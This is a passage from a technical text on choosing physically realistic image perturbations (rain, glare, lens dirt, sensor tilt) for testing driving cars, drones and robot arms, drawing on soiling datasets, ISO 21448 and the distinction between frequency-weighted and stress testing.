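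| Cloud cover | Dim, even light | No | No |

The renderer starts with the veil. It uses the same exponential as fog, with the attenuation set by the rainfall rate R in millimetres per hour and the distance d in kilometres:

```
t = exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)
```

At 100 mm per hour, this gives a visibility of about 440 metres. Forecasters in the United States call rain heavy from about 8 mm per hour, so 100 mm per hour is an extreme downpour, yet it veils distant objects less than moderate fog does. Most drops are too small in the image to do more than add to this veil. For one widely used driving camera, Tremblay and colleagues calculated that only 1.24% of the drops would appear large enough to cover a pixel at 50 mm per hour.

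A simulator calculates where each nearby drop is when the shutter opens and when it closes, then draws a streak between the two points. If a drop 3 metres away falls at 7 metres per second and the exposure lasts 5 milliseconds, the drop falls 35 millimetres, which makes a streak of about 12 pixels for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the car is also driving towards the drop at 20 metres per second, the drop comes 100 millimetres closer during the exposure, and the streaks fan out from the centre of the image, whereas they would be vertical for a parked car in still air.

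The brightness of a rain streak depends on the scene. A raindrop acts as a tiny lens that gathers light from an angle of about 165 degrees, so it has roughly the average brightness of its surroundings. It stands out against a dark hedge and almost vanishes against the sky, so drawing equally strong white lines across the whole picture is unrealistic. After adding the streaks, the renderer restores the picture's original average brightness, as automatic exposure would.

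Rendering rain this accurately is slow. At a rainfall rate of 100 mm per hour, one image took about 125 seconds on a single processor core. A minute of driving at 10 images per second would take nearly 21 hours to render, so a closed-loop test would need a much faster version. The renderer also draws some streaks that a solid object should hide.

To add wet roads and gloomy light, Tremblay and colleagues used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. They trained it on unrelated sets of clear and rainy photographs. It produced convincing wet surfaces, but it drew the reflection of a pole on a street without a pole. It also blurred whole images, probably because it couldn't separate the scene from the drops on the lens in its training pictures. It offers no control over the amount of rain and doesn't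 enforce consistency between frames, so a reflection may appear and disappear as the car drives.

In a survey, 67 people rated how realistic the rain looked on a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs scored 0.77, the GAN 0.68, the physical renderer 0.44 and a combination of the two 0.52. Three earlier methods scored between 0.08 and 0.30. People rated the GAN's images as more realistic than the physical renderer's, even though the GAN misplaces reflections and the renderer computes the drops correctly. Such ratings are therefore a fair measure of the overall look of a rainy street but a poor measure of its geometry.

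A comparison with real rain gave stronger evidence against simulating rain with streaks. Tremblay and colleagues collected rainy pictures from nuScenes, a set of driving recordings, and confirmed the weather from historical records. The pictures are dark, with heavily overcast skies and unfocused drops on the lens, but no falling rain is visible. Overlaying streaks would add visible falling rain, which these pictures lack, without reproducing the darkness, the overcast sky or the drops.

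An object detector scored 16.3% on these pictures, compared with 32.5% in clear weather. Further training on physically rendered rain raised its score in real rain to 19.7%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Adding the GAN's wet streets made almost no difference. Physically rendered rain did not help a network that estimates distances. Tremblay and colleagues call the improvements "quite modest". The missing drops on the lens are probably part of the reason.

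Driving tests should treat spray separately because it depends on traffic. It forms behind a lorry on a wet road, grows with the lorry's speed, and can hide the lorry's brake lights while the next lane remains clear. A tester could model it as a small bank of fog attached to each vehicle, with its own density and extent. If the agent drops back, the spray between it and the lorry then has room to thin out, so driving cautiously improves the agent's view, as it would on a real road.

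### Snow and glare

Snowflakes fall at about 1 metre per second. In the example above, a flake 3 metres from a parked car would move by less than 2 pixels during the exposure, so it appears as a speck, whereas a raindrop appears as a streak. At motorway speed the car's movement affects the image more than the flakes' fall does, and flakes streak outwards too. At night the headlamps light the nearest flakes, which can become the brightest objects in view.

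An overlay of flakes imitates falling snow but not snow on the ground, which hides lane markings and kerbs and so changes the environment itself. It also doesn't imitate snow that sticks to the camera's cover and blocks the view.

Glare comes from a bright source such as a low sun or an oncoming headlamp. Its light scatters within the lens and spreads over much of the image, adding about the same amount to near and far objects in the same part of the image. A veil that ignores distance is therefore defensible for glare, though it is wrong for fog. The veil has to be added to the linear pixel values. Suppose a lane marking has a linear value of 0.4 and the road 0.2, so the marking is twice as bright. A veil of 0.4 raises them to 0.8 and 0.6, and the marking is then only a third brighter. Around the source, the pixels saturate and all detail is lost.

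The glare also has to follow the light source across the image. When the car turns right, a sun that was straight ahead moves towards the left of the image, so glare that stayed at the centre of every frame would be unrealistic.

### Why dust on the lens does not look like dots

Dirt on a camera is much too close for the lens to focus on. For example, a camera might have a focal length of 4 millimetres, a lens opening 2 millimetres wide and pixels of 3 micrometres, with a clear cover 10 millimetres in front of the lens. A speck of dust 0.2 millimetres across lands on the cover.

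Light from a distant point reaches the camera as a parallel beam that fills the 2-millimetre opening. A speck of dirt 0.2 millimetres wide can block at most (0.2 / 2)² = 1% of the beam's area. The rest of the light passes around the speck and still reaches the correct pixel.

The speck's shadow is also very wide. Expressed in pixels, the focal length is 4 / 0.003, or 1,333. By the defocus formula, with the lens focused far away, each point on the cover spreads over 1,333 × 2 / 10 = 267 pixels. The speck's own width adds another 27:

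```
shadow width = 1,333 × (2 + 0.2) / 10 ≈ 290 pixels
```

The result is a faint round shadow about 290 pixels wide and at most 1% darker than its surroundings. On a mid-grey road, that is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white. A sharp black dot could therefore be a cluster of dead pixels, but not dust on the cover. The small black rectangles that *DeepXplore* used for dirt are unrealistic for the same reason.

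Many specks together do affect the image. If dust covers a fifth of the glass evenly, every pixel loses about a fifth of its light, and automatic exposure can make up for that. The dust also scatters light into the lens. When the sun shines on it, it produces a bright veil that hides the scene. A useful general form is

```
I = J · (1 − a) + S
```

where a is the share of light that the dirt blocks at a given pixel and S is the light that it scatters there. The equation resembles the one for fog, but a depends on the position in the image instead of the distance of the object. S changes with the direction of the sun, so the same dirty cover may be harmless at noon and blinding in the evening.

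A realistic mud mask has a solid centre, because thick mud can block the whole beam, and a broad soft edge. A splash 6 millimetres wide on the same cover produces a blot that is completely dark across the middle 1,333 × (6 − 2) / 10 = 533 pixels and fades gradually to nothing over 267 pixels on each side.

A water drop on the lens lets most of the light through but bends it, acting as a crude extra lens. The patch of the image behind the drop therefore shows a blurred and displaced mixture of the scene, often including bright sky, which darkening the patch does not reproduce.

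These numbers depend heavily on the camera. If the opening is 0.5 millimetres wide, the same 0.2-millimetre speck blocks up to 16% of the light and leaves a visible smudge. If instead the cover is 50 millimetres away, the speck still blocks 1%, but its shadow shrinks to about 59 pixels. A tester can measure these distances on the actual camera, or dirty the cover and photograph a white wall to record the pattern.

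Dirt also has to persist from one frame to the next. Water creeps, runs or shakes in the wind, but dried mud does not move. If a tester covers a fifth of the image with mud and draws a new random pattern for every frame, a given patch of road will stay hidden for five frames in a row only 0.03% of the time, so an agent that combines frames could see almost everything. With real mud, the covered part of the view stays hidden until something cleans the lens, and the agent can see an object behind it only by moving or by using another camera.

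### Recordings of real dirt

The car-parts maker Valeo has produced much of the public research on lens soiling. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) defines two classes of soiling by their effect on the image. A region is *opaque* if you cannot tell what would appear there without the dirt, and *transparent* if it is blurred or distorted but the scene's colours are still visible. Water can also count as opaque under this definition, and in the paper's recordings it often did.

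The dataset contains 76,448 images, made by taking every tenth frame from short recordings, and annotators outlined the dirt by hand. Of the 45,868 training images, about half were clean, a quarter had only opaque dirt and a tenth had only transparent dirt. The remaining sixth had both, so a test that applies mud and water only separately would leave out a common case. These proportions reflect what the recording teams collected and are weak evidence of how often dirt occurs in normal driving.

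*WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) is a public dataset that includes 5,000 annotated soiling images from four fisheye cameras, which together cover the full circle around a car. These cameras sit outside the body, exposed to mud and water from the wheels, whereas a forward driving camera usually sits behind the windscreen, where wipers clean the glass. Dirt patterns from the fisheye cameras are therefore a doubtful substitute for dirt in front of a forward camera.

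Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, added a semi-transparent class, divided the image into tiles and estimated the share of each class in every tile. In their example, a network rates a tile as 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent. A system that picks the largest class would call this tile clean and leave the washer off, although dirt affects more than half of it. For a perturbation test, coverage by tile measures severity better than a level from 1 to 5 because it records where the dirt is, and mud over the lane harms steering more than the same amount over the sky.

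The boundaries between classes are uncertain. Das and colleagues' network labelled 24% of transparent tiles as semi-transparent, and human annotators were also inconsistent. The network often mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt. In *SoilingNet*, motion blur was often mistaken for transparent dirt. A car that slows or washes its lens when it detects dirt could therefore do so by mistake, so testing its response requires images with glare and blur but no dirt.

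Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) report in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that the WoodScape soiling dataset has imprecise outlines and data leakage, meaning that information from the test images is available in training. Leakage is likely in soiling recordings because mud stays on the lens, so two frames taken seconds apart show the same splash. If one is used for training and the other for testing, a network can score well by memorizing the splash. Scores on the original split may therefore be too high, and masks taken from it will have the same imprecise outlines. Beránek and colleagues built a much smaller corrected dataset and reached comparable results with far less training time.

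### Generated dirt

Recordings of real dirt also have no clean-lens version of the same drive, so nobody can measure exactly what the dirt changed. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by generating dirt on clean images. In its basic method, a GAN turns a clean image into a soiled one, and a second network produces a mask of the pixels that look dirty. The software blurs the mask's edge to imitate the soft edge of real dirt, then copies only the dirty region onto the original image, leaving the rest unchanged. The method works for opaque dirt but not reliably for water.

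Their newer method, DirtyGAN, learns the shapes of real dirt patterns from the WoodScape outlines. It can then produce new shapes between two known ones and restrict the GAN so that it alters only the chosen area. Slowly changing one shape into another could imitate water spreading over the lens, although they did not test an agent with such a sequence.

People without experience of soiled images could not tell the generated pictures from real ones, but experts sometimes could, from unfamiliar patterns or blurry texture. A dirt detector trained on 8,000 real images scored 74% on other real images, while one trained on 8,000 generated images scored 47%. Training on both sets gave 92%, so the generated dirt was a useful supplement, though it lacked much of the variety of real dirt.

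*Let's Get Dirty* also measured how much dirt harms semantic segmentation, using 10,000 pairs of clean and soiled images from the basic method. A network trained on clean images scored 56.6% on clean WoodScape images and 34.8% on the soiled copies. On Cityscapes, its score fell from 38.1% to 26.6%. The images in each pair differ only in the dirt, so the dirt caused the whole drop. The size of the drop is specific to this mixture of dirt patterns, and larger splashes would have increased it.

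Training on soiled images raised the WoodScape score on soiled images to 48.2% and reduced the score on clean ones to 52.1%. The training labels included the scene behind the dirt, and the network learned to guess what it could not see, though less reliably than with a clean view. Part of the gain may come from this guessing. Continuing the line of a kerb behind a small splash is sensible, but if the network fills a large blot with empty road, the rest of the car's system may miss a pedestrian there.

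*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) transfers WoodScape dirt patterns to the nuScenes driving recordings. The software reduces each pattern to a mask of dirty and clean pixels, softens the mask's edges and blurs the image inside it. Blurring is a reasonable way to imitate the intended effect, a thin layer of mist or moisture on the lens. It imitates mud poorly because mud blocks light, and the mask no longer shows which parts of the original pattern were opaque. The patterns come from fisheye cameras, while the nuScenes cameras have a narrower view. A tester who reuses such masks should set the width of the soft edge based on the new camera's lens opening and its distance from the glass, and keep each mask in place for the whole drive.

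## How the system and its setting determine which perturbations to use

The system and its surroundings determine whether a perturbation belongs in the test, how strong it can get and how long it lasts, while the physics of the perturbation determines how it should look. For example, a mud mask with a realistic soft edge is still the wrong test if mud never stays on the system's camera.

### The same alteration on different systems

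Mud belongs in tests of a surround-view camera on the outside of a car, but rarely in tests of a forward camera behind a wiped windscreen. Wiper blades and dashboard reflections can affect the forward camera but not one mounted on the body. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) lists both among the causes of camera errors. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) adds reflections of a lit cabin at night. At 45 wiper cycles a minute, a blade passes the camera about every 0.7 seconds and spoils a few frames each time.

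A tilted horizon is ordinary for a multirotor drone with a camera fixed to its frame, because the drone tilts to move sideways. At constant altitude, a tilt of θ gives a sideways acceleration of g · tan θ, or about 3.6 m/s² at 20 degrees. A road car that rolls by 20 degrees is on a steep bank or about to turn over. When the drone really tilts, its state changes and its motion sensors measure the tilt. Rotating the image while those sensors still measure no tilt imitates a camera that has slipped on its mount.

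Small sensor tilts are realistic for cars and can cause large errors in estimated distance. The Association's framework mentions uneven loading, which changes the direction in which a sensor points. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, mounted 1.4 metres above a flat road, the base of a vehicle 50 metres ahead appears 28 pixels below the horizon. One degree of pitch shifts the image by about 17 pixels, so a system that assumes a level camera would put the vehicle at 31 or 133 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

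Falling snow is unrealistic at any severity for a robot arm that works indoors. If the arm travels between a freezer and a humid loading bay, however, its lens will mist over, so condensation is the cold-related perturbation to use. Gao and colleagues note in their taxonomy for robot arms that some tasks have no meaningful version of some kinds of change.

Airborne dust hardly concerns that arm, but it is common in quarries, on dry fields and on building sites. The fog equation still applies, with brown in place of white. Unlike fog, a dust cloud often has a nearby source, such as the truck ahead, the machine's own wheels or an emptying bucket, so a digger may get its view back by waiting ten seconds. Dust also settles on the lens, so the cloud and the film on the lens belong in the same test. People can't drive in sandstorms, and Zhang and colleagues found hardly any tests of automated road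 vehicles in them, so research on those vehicles offers little help with dust.

An agent that plays an emulated video game receives its frames directly from a program, with no camera to introduce defocus or motion blur. Blurring the frames can show whether the agent relies on fine detail, but the resulting failure rate doesn't describe any condition the agent will meet. Frames may repeat if the computer is overloaded, and compression may damage them if they travel over a network. If a camera films the monitor instead, blur, reflections and a tilted picture all become realistic.

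### A selection procedure

The following steps lead from a description of the system to a list of perturbations.

1. Describe the cameras, their mounting and the operating conditions, and list everything that corrects the image before the policy receives it. The WoodScape cameras of Yogamani and colleagues, for example, adjust exposure, amplification and white balance automatically, and can record light levels that differ by a factor of a million. The list should also include other sensors, since radar may still detect a car that fog hides from the camera, and the operator's own rules. Zhang and colleagues describe a driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan that stops running when its wipers have to work continuously. Hours of steady rain are outside its operating conditions, but the onset of rain is not.

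2. List the causes that remain. A useful order is outwards from the camera: the vehicle and its sensor, the glass in front of the sensor, the surroundings, and finally the object that the agent has to recognise. Each correction can fail, so a worn wiper blade or a stuck exposure control goes on the list as well.

3. Choose a model for each cause, using distances for fog, the camera's speed for motion blur and the distance between glass and lens for dirt. If there is no good model, photograph the condition with the actual camera. Testers who use a simulator should compare it with reality in clear conditions before adding any disturbance, as the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association recommends. Otherwise they can't tell whether a later mismatch comes from the fog model or from the simulated camera.

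4. Bound the severity in physical units, using the operating conditions and the local climate. Zhang and colleagues note that rain above 50 millimetres per hour counts as violent and is rare even in the tropics, and they criticise a radar simulation that went up to 400. Units need care too, because some authors define visibility by a contrast threshold of 2% instead of 5%. Fog with a visibility of 100 metres on the 2% definition has a visibility of only 77 metres on the 5% one.

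5. Set how long each condition lasts and how often it occurs. Overexposure at a tunnel exit is brief, because the exposure control reacts to the brightness of the previous frame and catches up. Snow that melts on a lens and freezes again can block the view until the next thaw. Weather records and maintenance logs are better guides to frequency than a collection of test images, which somebody assembled in order to contain bad weather.

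6. Decide which causes occur together, and which exclude each other. Rain usually comes with dim light and wet glass. Dense fog and crisp shadows do not go together.

The table takes three imaginary systems through these steps. The figures are illustrative, and a manufacturer would replace them with measurements.

| | Road car | Inspection drone | Warehouse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | One, behind the windscreen | One, exposed, on a levelling mount | One on the wrist, one on a post |
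| Operating conditions | Motorways, day and night, rain, up to 130 km/h | Bridges by day, no rain, wind up to 10 m/s | Indoors, under fixed lamps |
| Existing corrections | Wipers, washer, automatic exposure, radar | Levelling mount, automatic exposure, cleaning before take-off | Steady light, weekly cleaning |
| Causes that remain | Fog, spray, drops between wipes, low sun, reflections | Blur in gusts, deep shade, drips from the bridge, stuck mount | Failed lamp, dust film, defocus at close range, knocked post |
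| Models | Fog equation with distances, light-bending drops, veil that follows the sun | Streaks from turning speed, exposure applied to raw values, image rotation | Dimmed raw values with noise, distance-based defocus, fixed shift of one view |
| Severity limits | Visibility down to 50 m | Streaks up to 10 pixels, tilt up to 20° | Light down to a quarter, film that blocks 10%, post turned by 2° |
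| Duration and frequency | Fog for hours on a few days a year, drops for under a second throughout rain | Gusts for seconds on most flights, a drip until landing on a few | Lamp out for hours a few times a year, post out of line until recalibration |
| Causes that coincide | Rain, dim light, spray and drops | Deep shade, long exposure and gusts | Failed lamp, noise and motion blur |
| Left out | Mud that stays for the whole drive | Snow, night | Fog, rain, snow |

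A tester could use the same model of a water drop for the car and the drone, but not the same duration. At 30 frames per second, a drop on the car's windscreen lasts about 20 frames before a wiper removes it. A drop on the drone's lens early in a 20-minute flight could stay for nearly 36,000 frames. With the car's duration, the drone's view would clear almost at once, and the drone would never need to turn back.

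The severity limits need to extend past the conditions the car was designed for. Fog can thicken faster than a car can leave the motorway, so the car will sometimes be driving in worse conditions than those. Tests in visibility of 30 or 40 metres are therefore legitimate for this car, provided the tester scores the handover or the safe stop and not the steering.

### The same reasoning in safety standards

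Engineers of road vehicles call the operating conditions in the table the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a particular driving system is designed to work, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association takes this definition from the standard ISO 34501 and distinguishes it from the *operational domain*, a term in ISO 34503 for any set of operating conditions, including those found in a real place. For example, a mountain road with frequent fog may be the operational domain of a car whose design domain excludes fog. The Association requires the system to detect whether it is still inside its design domain and to have a fallback for when it leaves.

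ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts, such as a dead image sensor. ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's sensors or decision rules are inadequate for the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a working image sensor.

In ISO 21448, a *triggering condition* is a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Low sun, which is harmless on an empty road, becomes a triggering condition if it hides a stationary lorry and the car therefore fails to brake. An image perturbation can simulate low sun, but the test also needs the lorry. The Japanese framework uses "trigger condition" for a later stage, when the risk has already materialised and directly affects the driving task.

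The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association starts from physical principles to find these conditions. It argues that a tester has to break rain down into effects such as a weaker sensor signal and less grip on the road, even though "rain" is a sufficient description for a person. Its framework defines a *perception disturbance* as anything that prevents a sensor from correctly detecting its surroundings. For cameras, the framework provides a large matrix with causes in the rows and mechanisms in the columns. The mechanisms follow the path of the light through the optics, image sensor and image processing, then continue into recognition and tracking.

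Each filled cell has one of three grades. Blockage by mud, snow or ice has a large effect, blockage by water, insects or bird droppings a medium one, and blockage by a wiper blade a small one. The grades are coarse and are not failure rates. The matrix is most useful for suggesting perturbations to test, since it includes many causes that the common corruptions omit, such as cracks in the windscreen, vibration from tyre chains, and road signs lit by fluorescent lamps that flicker at 50 or 60 hertz.

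The framework treats causes in the same column as interchangeable because they act through the same mechanism. A tester can select one or a few of them, if they are at least as severe as anything expected in the design domain and the test site or simulator can reproduce them. The tester also excludes causes that don't apply to the system. This keeps the number of tests manageable. For an agent that acts over time, however, the substitutes must also match in duration. Mud and a passing wiper blade can both block the view, but only the mud is still there two seconds later. The framework partly accounts for this by including the rate of change and the duration among the quantities that describe disturbances from fog, rain and snow.

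The Association applies a similar rule to combinations, testing two disturbances together only if their mechanisms could amplify each other. Darkness and movement qualify because motion blur is worse in dim light. The Association acknowledges that falling rain and drops on the sensor cover can occur together, but treats them as mutually exclusive to keep the evaluation systematic. This is reasonable for tracing the cause of an error but a poor basis for estimating performance in rain, since the real rainy photographs that Tremblay and colleagues collected combined dark skies with drops on the lens.

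The framework judges a system only on events that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. The severity limit therefore also helps separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. In fog so dense that even such a driver could not avoid a collision, the system should reduce the harm, but the collision should not count as an ordinary failure.

Some validation work for ISO 21448 alters the simulated perception instead of the image. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* injects perception shortcomings, some generic and others specific to one sensor technology. A tester might, for example, delete a pedestrian from the list of detected objects. This avoids having to render realistic fog, but the tester must know which detections fog would remove. It also requires a separate perception stage, which a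 policy that maps images directly to steering angles lacks.

### Testing by frequency and testing on purpose

After listing the conditions, the tester has to decide how many runs to give each one. One option is to match real driving, so that a condition that accounts for 1% of driving gets 1% of the runs. The other is a stress test, which deliberately seeks out rare and difficult conditions. Both produce a failure rate, but only the first rate estimates how often the system would fail in ordinary driving.

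Zhang and colleagues cite a worldwide average of precipitation 11% of the time. Suppose that a car encounters precipitation on 11% of its trips and dense fog on 0.1%, and that it fails at the following invented rates.

| Condition | Share of trips | Failure rate in that condition | Failures per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.9% | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Rain or snow | 11% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Dense fog | 0.1% | 20% | 2.0 |

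The overall failure rate is the sum of each condition's share of trips multiplied by its failure rate, here about 4 failures per 10,000 trips. It estimates the rate an owner or a regulator would see on the road. Half of these failures occur in fog, but a frequency-weighted test would need many runs to show this, because there is a 37% chance that 1,000 randomly chosen trips include no fog.

A stress test of 200 trips in dense fog would produce about 40 failures, enough to study what goes wrong and to check whether a repair works. This 20% is a *conditional* rate, the chance of failure given dense fog. Quoting it as the car's overall failure rate would make the car look 500 times worse than it is. Many benchmarks report an average that weights every condition equally. For this car that average is 6.7%, which is neither the risk on the road nor the risk in any one kind of weather.

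Testers can estimate an overall rate by weighting stress-test results by how often each condition actually occurs, which takes far fewer runs than waiting for fog to occur by chance. The estimate depends on accurate frequencies. If fog is three times as common as the tester assumed, the overall rate doubles to about 8 per 10,000. The worldwide average for precipitation is also a poor weight for any particular vehicle, since the Michigan shuttle stays out of steady rain but a delivery van in Bergen has to drive in it.

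Testers need to choose the severity of each condition with the same care. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association tests fog and snow with objects of the same colour as their background, such as grey on asphalt or white on snow, because these give the least contrast. This is a sensible way to look for a limit, but the failure rate in fog then applies only to objects that match their background. Multiplying it by the frequency of fog would exaggerate the risk.

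A pass also means something different in each case. If n independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 foggy trips without a failure show that the failure rate in that fog is below about 1%, but they do not measure the rate in low sun. To show that the overall rate is below 4 per 10,000, the tester would need 7,500 failure-free trips, with conditions in realistic proportions. Consecutive frames from one drive do not count as independent runs.

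For failures as rare as serious crashes, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. The Japanese framework cites an estimate that demonstrating safety at 95% confidence would take about 11 billion miles of driving, which the developer would have to repeat after changing the system. The framework also argues that distance alone does not guarantee coverage, since a hazard may appear only after release. It therefore derives the conditions from physics and uses traffic and accident data to check for gaps.

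Neither approach replaces the other. A stress test contains only the conditions its designers thought of, while ordinary driving can reveal others, and ISO 21448 requires developers to deal with both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Rarity alone is a weak reason to drop a condition. The framework excludes one kind of laser-scanner error, caused by reflections inside the sensor, because it is infrequent, but in the invented example above, the rarest condition caused half of the failures.

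## Perturbations that produce observations no real system would meet

A tester can choose a condition that occurs where the system operates, keep its severity within limits, and still create images that no camera would produce. Many of these images look convincing individually, and the fault shows only when the tester compares them with the scene, the other cameras' images, earlier frames, or the other perturbations in the same run.

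### How realism fails

The simplest failure is a single image that no real camera could produce. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of perturbation from earlier research. One of them, false colour, swaps, averages or inverts the colour channels. Swapped channels occur in practice, because software can read red and blue in the wrong order. Inverting all the channels produces a photographic negative, with a dark sky and bright tyres, which no lens, sensor or weather would cause.

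Some perturbations imitate a real effect at an impossible strength. *DeepTest*, the 2017 tool for testing driving networks, shears road images so that upright posts lean. Real cameras that read the sensor row by row do this too, because they record the lower rows slightly later than the upper ones. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels reads 600 rows in 20 milliseconds, then in a car turning at 0.5 radians per second the bottom row shifts by 10 pixels relative to the top, a shear of about 0.02. *DeepTest* uses shears from 0.1 to 1. With this camera, the mildest would require a turn of 3 radians per second, which a drone can manage but a road car can't, and the strongest would require almost five full turns per second.

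An effect can also conflict with the scene, like rain streaks over a dry road. A short clip of this may be realistic, since roads look dry for the first seconds of a shower, but after ten minutes of steady rain the asphalt would be dark and reflect other vehicles' lights. A car that has learned to slow down on wet-looking roads will keep its speed in such a test, and the tester may record a failure that real rain would not cause.

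If a system has several cameras, the perturbed images may be inconsistent with each other. For example, a car might have a forward camera and another pointing 60 degrees to the right, each with a 120-degree field of view. A low sun 10 degrees to the right of the car's heading must appear in both images, 10 degrees right of centre in the forward image and 50 degrees left of centre in the side image. If the tester draws the glare separately for each camera and puts it 20 degrees right of centre in the side image, the sun's positions in the two images correspond to directions 70 degrees apart. Real images can differ in some ways, since mud may cover one lens and each camera may set its own exposure, but the sun's direction relative to the car must match.

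A sequence becomes impossible when something in it changes faster than it could in reality. The usual example is dirt redrawn for every frame. Visibility can fall from 600 metres to 50 within several seconds at the edge of a fog bank, but not between consecutive frames, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers only 0.7 metres in that time.

Finally, a tester may combine effects that cannot occur together, such as a brown dust cloud and a downpour, which would wash the dust out of the air. Automatic searches are prone to this. *DeepTest* picks two transformations at random, applies both, and keeps the result if it activates neurons that earlier test images did not. It may then alter the new image again. It does not check whether the transformations could occur together, so it may rotate a road image by 30 degrees and enlarge it sixfold.

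### What should persist from frame to frame

In *RoboPRO*, a simulated benchmark by Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), a two-armed robot performs 80 tasks in two kitchens, a study and an office. The program chooses the lighting at random when it sets up the scene and keeps it for the whole episode, but it applies blur and a shift of the whole image separately to each frame. The blur always has the same strength. The shift, which represents vibration of the robot's platform, is a new random number of whole pixels, up to 5, in each frame.

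Fixed lighting suits short tasks under room lamps. It doesn't cover a lamp that fails halfway through, but that omission doesn't make any image impossible. The lighting perturbation also switches directional light and shadows on and off. A tester who copies it should switch the two together, because strong directional lamplight without shadows is impossible.

The pixel shift is harder to defend. If a platform sways twice a second by 5 pixels each way, the image moves by at most about 2 pixels between frames at 30 frames per second, whereas shifts drawn independently for each frame can make it jump by 10. A motor that shakes the camera about 50 times a second could produce jumps of that size, but a 10-millisecond exposure would then span half a vibration and smear the image by at least 5 pixels. Vibration would produce sharp images that jump from frame to frame only if the exposure were very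 short, as it might be in strong light.

Redrawing the shift for each frame also makes the test easier. For a camera with a focal length of 300 pixels, a shift of 5 pixels displaces an object half a metre away by about 8 millimetres. A knocked camera mount produces the same error in every frame. If the program instead draws a new shift between −5 and 5 pixels for each frame, the average over ten frames is typically off by only about 1 pixel, or less than 2 millimetres. A robot arm that corrects its course at every frame averages out these errors as it moves. It might therefore pass with redrawn shifts of up to 5 pixels but miss every grasp with a constant shift of 3 pixels. A claim that a policy tolerates a certain shift is incomplete unless it also states how long each shift lasts.

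A tester can vary the duration without changing the typical size of the error. Let b be the shift in one frame, ε a fresh random draw with the same spread as b, and ρ a number between 0 and 1:

```
b(next frame) = ρ · b(this frame) + √(1 − ρ²) · ε
```

The shift is redrawn in every frame when ρ = 0 and never changes when ρ = 1. When ρ = 0.95, it drifts and loses most of its correlation with the starting value after about 20 frames. Running the same task at several values of ρ shows whether the policy is sensitive to the size of the error or mainly to its persistence.

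The table gives suitable timing for some common quantities and indicates whether several cameras should share them.

| Quantity | When it should change | Shared between cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Room light | At the start, or when a lamp switches | Yes |
| Direction of the sun | Slowly; its place in the image follows the vehicle's turns | Yes |
| Dried dirt | Not until something cleans the lens | No |
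| Shifted mount | Not until another knock or a repair | Only on the same mount |
| Automatic exposure | Over several frames, following the light | Usually no |
| Vibration | Continuously | Yes, if they share a platform |
| Shot noise | In every frame | No |

### Strange states and unreachable states

An image can be realistic even though the situation it shows is impossible. In a closed-loop test, however, a policy that misreads fog may steer the car onto the hard shoulder and leave it at 30 degrees to the lane. The camera then records a view that would not appear in training recordings of careful human drivers. This view is still valid, because the car got there by its own actions under the simulated physics, so any failure that follows is part of the result.

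A tester who edits the state directly has no assurance that a real system could reach it. Suppose a program chooses the car's position, heading and speed separately, and puts the car in the middle of a bend with a radius of 20 metres, travelling along its lane at 30 metres per second. Staying in that lane takes a sideways acceleration of 30² / 20 = 45 m/s², more than four times what ordinary tyres can provide. No car could have reached that point at that speed, and this one will leave the road whatever the policy does. The tester can't detect the problem by looking at the camera image, because it is an ordinary picture of a bend.

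Reachability has a simple definition in terms of the transition rule p(s′ | s, a) from the formal picture of an agent:

```
R(0)     = all states in which a run can start
R(t + 1) = all s′ with p(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in R(t) and some action a
```

A state is reachable if it belongs to R(t) for some t. The definition allows any action, even one the current policy would never choose, because a retrained policy might choose it. The transition rule should also include gusts, other road users and anything else that can push the agent off course.

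In practice, nobody can list all these states for a car. A tester who wants unusual starting points can save snapshots from earlier runs, including runs with a poor policy or random pushes, and restart from them. Every snapshot is reachable in that simulator because an earlier run reached it. If the policy combines several frames, the tester also has to restore the recent images. Otherwise the policy receives past images from one place and a current image from another, which is an impossible observation even if both places are reachable.

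### False alarms and wasted training

A failure on an impossible observation, or from an unreachable state, is a false alarm because the deployed system will never encounter those conditions. Such cases can cause most of the failures in a test even when they are a minority of the runs. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 runs use impossible images, and that the policy fails in half of these and in 2% of the others. The tester counts 164 failures, of which 150 are false alarms, and reports a failure rate of 16.4% instead of 2%. Engineers who then investigate the failures in random order will spend about 90% of their time on false alarms.

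Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* that invalid images can also create false confidence. Running tests on these images takes time away from testing images the system could encounter, so real faults may go undetected while the number of passed tests grows.

Training on impossible cases also causes problems. A network that learns to drive on colour negatives learns to rely less on colour, which it needs to tell a red light from a green one. A network trained with dirt that moves in every frame can learn to recover the scene by combining frames, which won't help when real mud stays in place. Every action from an unreachable state, such as the car in the bend, ends in a crash, so training there teaches the policy nothing useful.

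These problems do not always occur. The driving policy of Lambertenghi and colleagues drove better in simulated bad weather after further training on their perturbations, several of which have no physical cause. Varied training images can discourage a network from relying on accidental details, even if some of the images are impossible. Comparing equal amounts of training on realistic and unrealistic images would show whether, and by how much, realistic ones work better.

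### How testers judge validity

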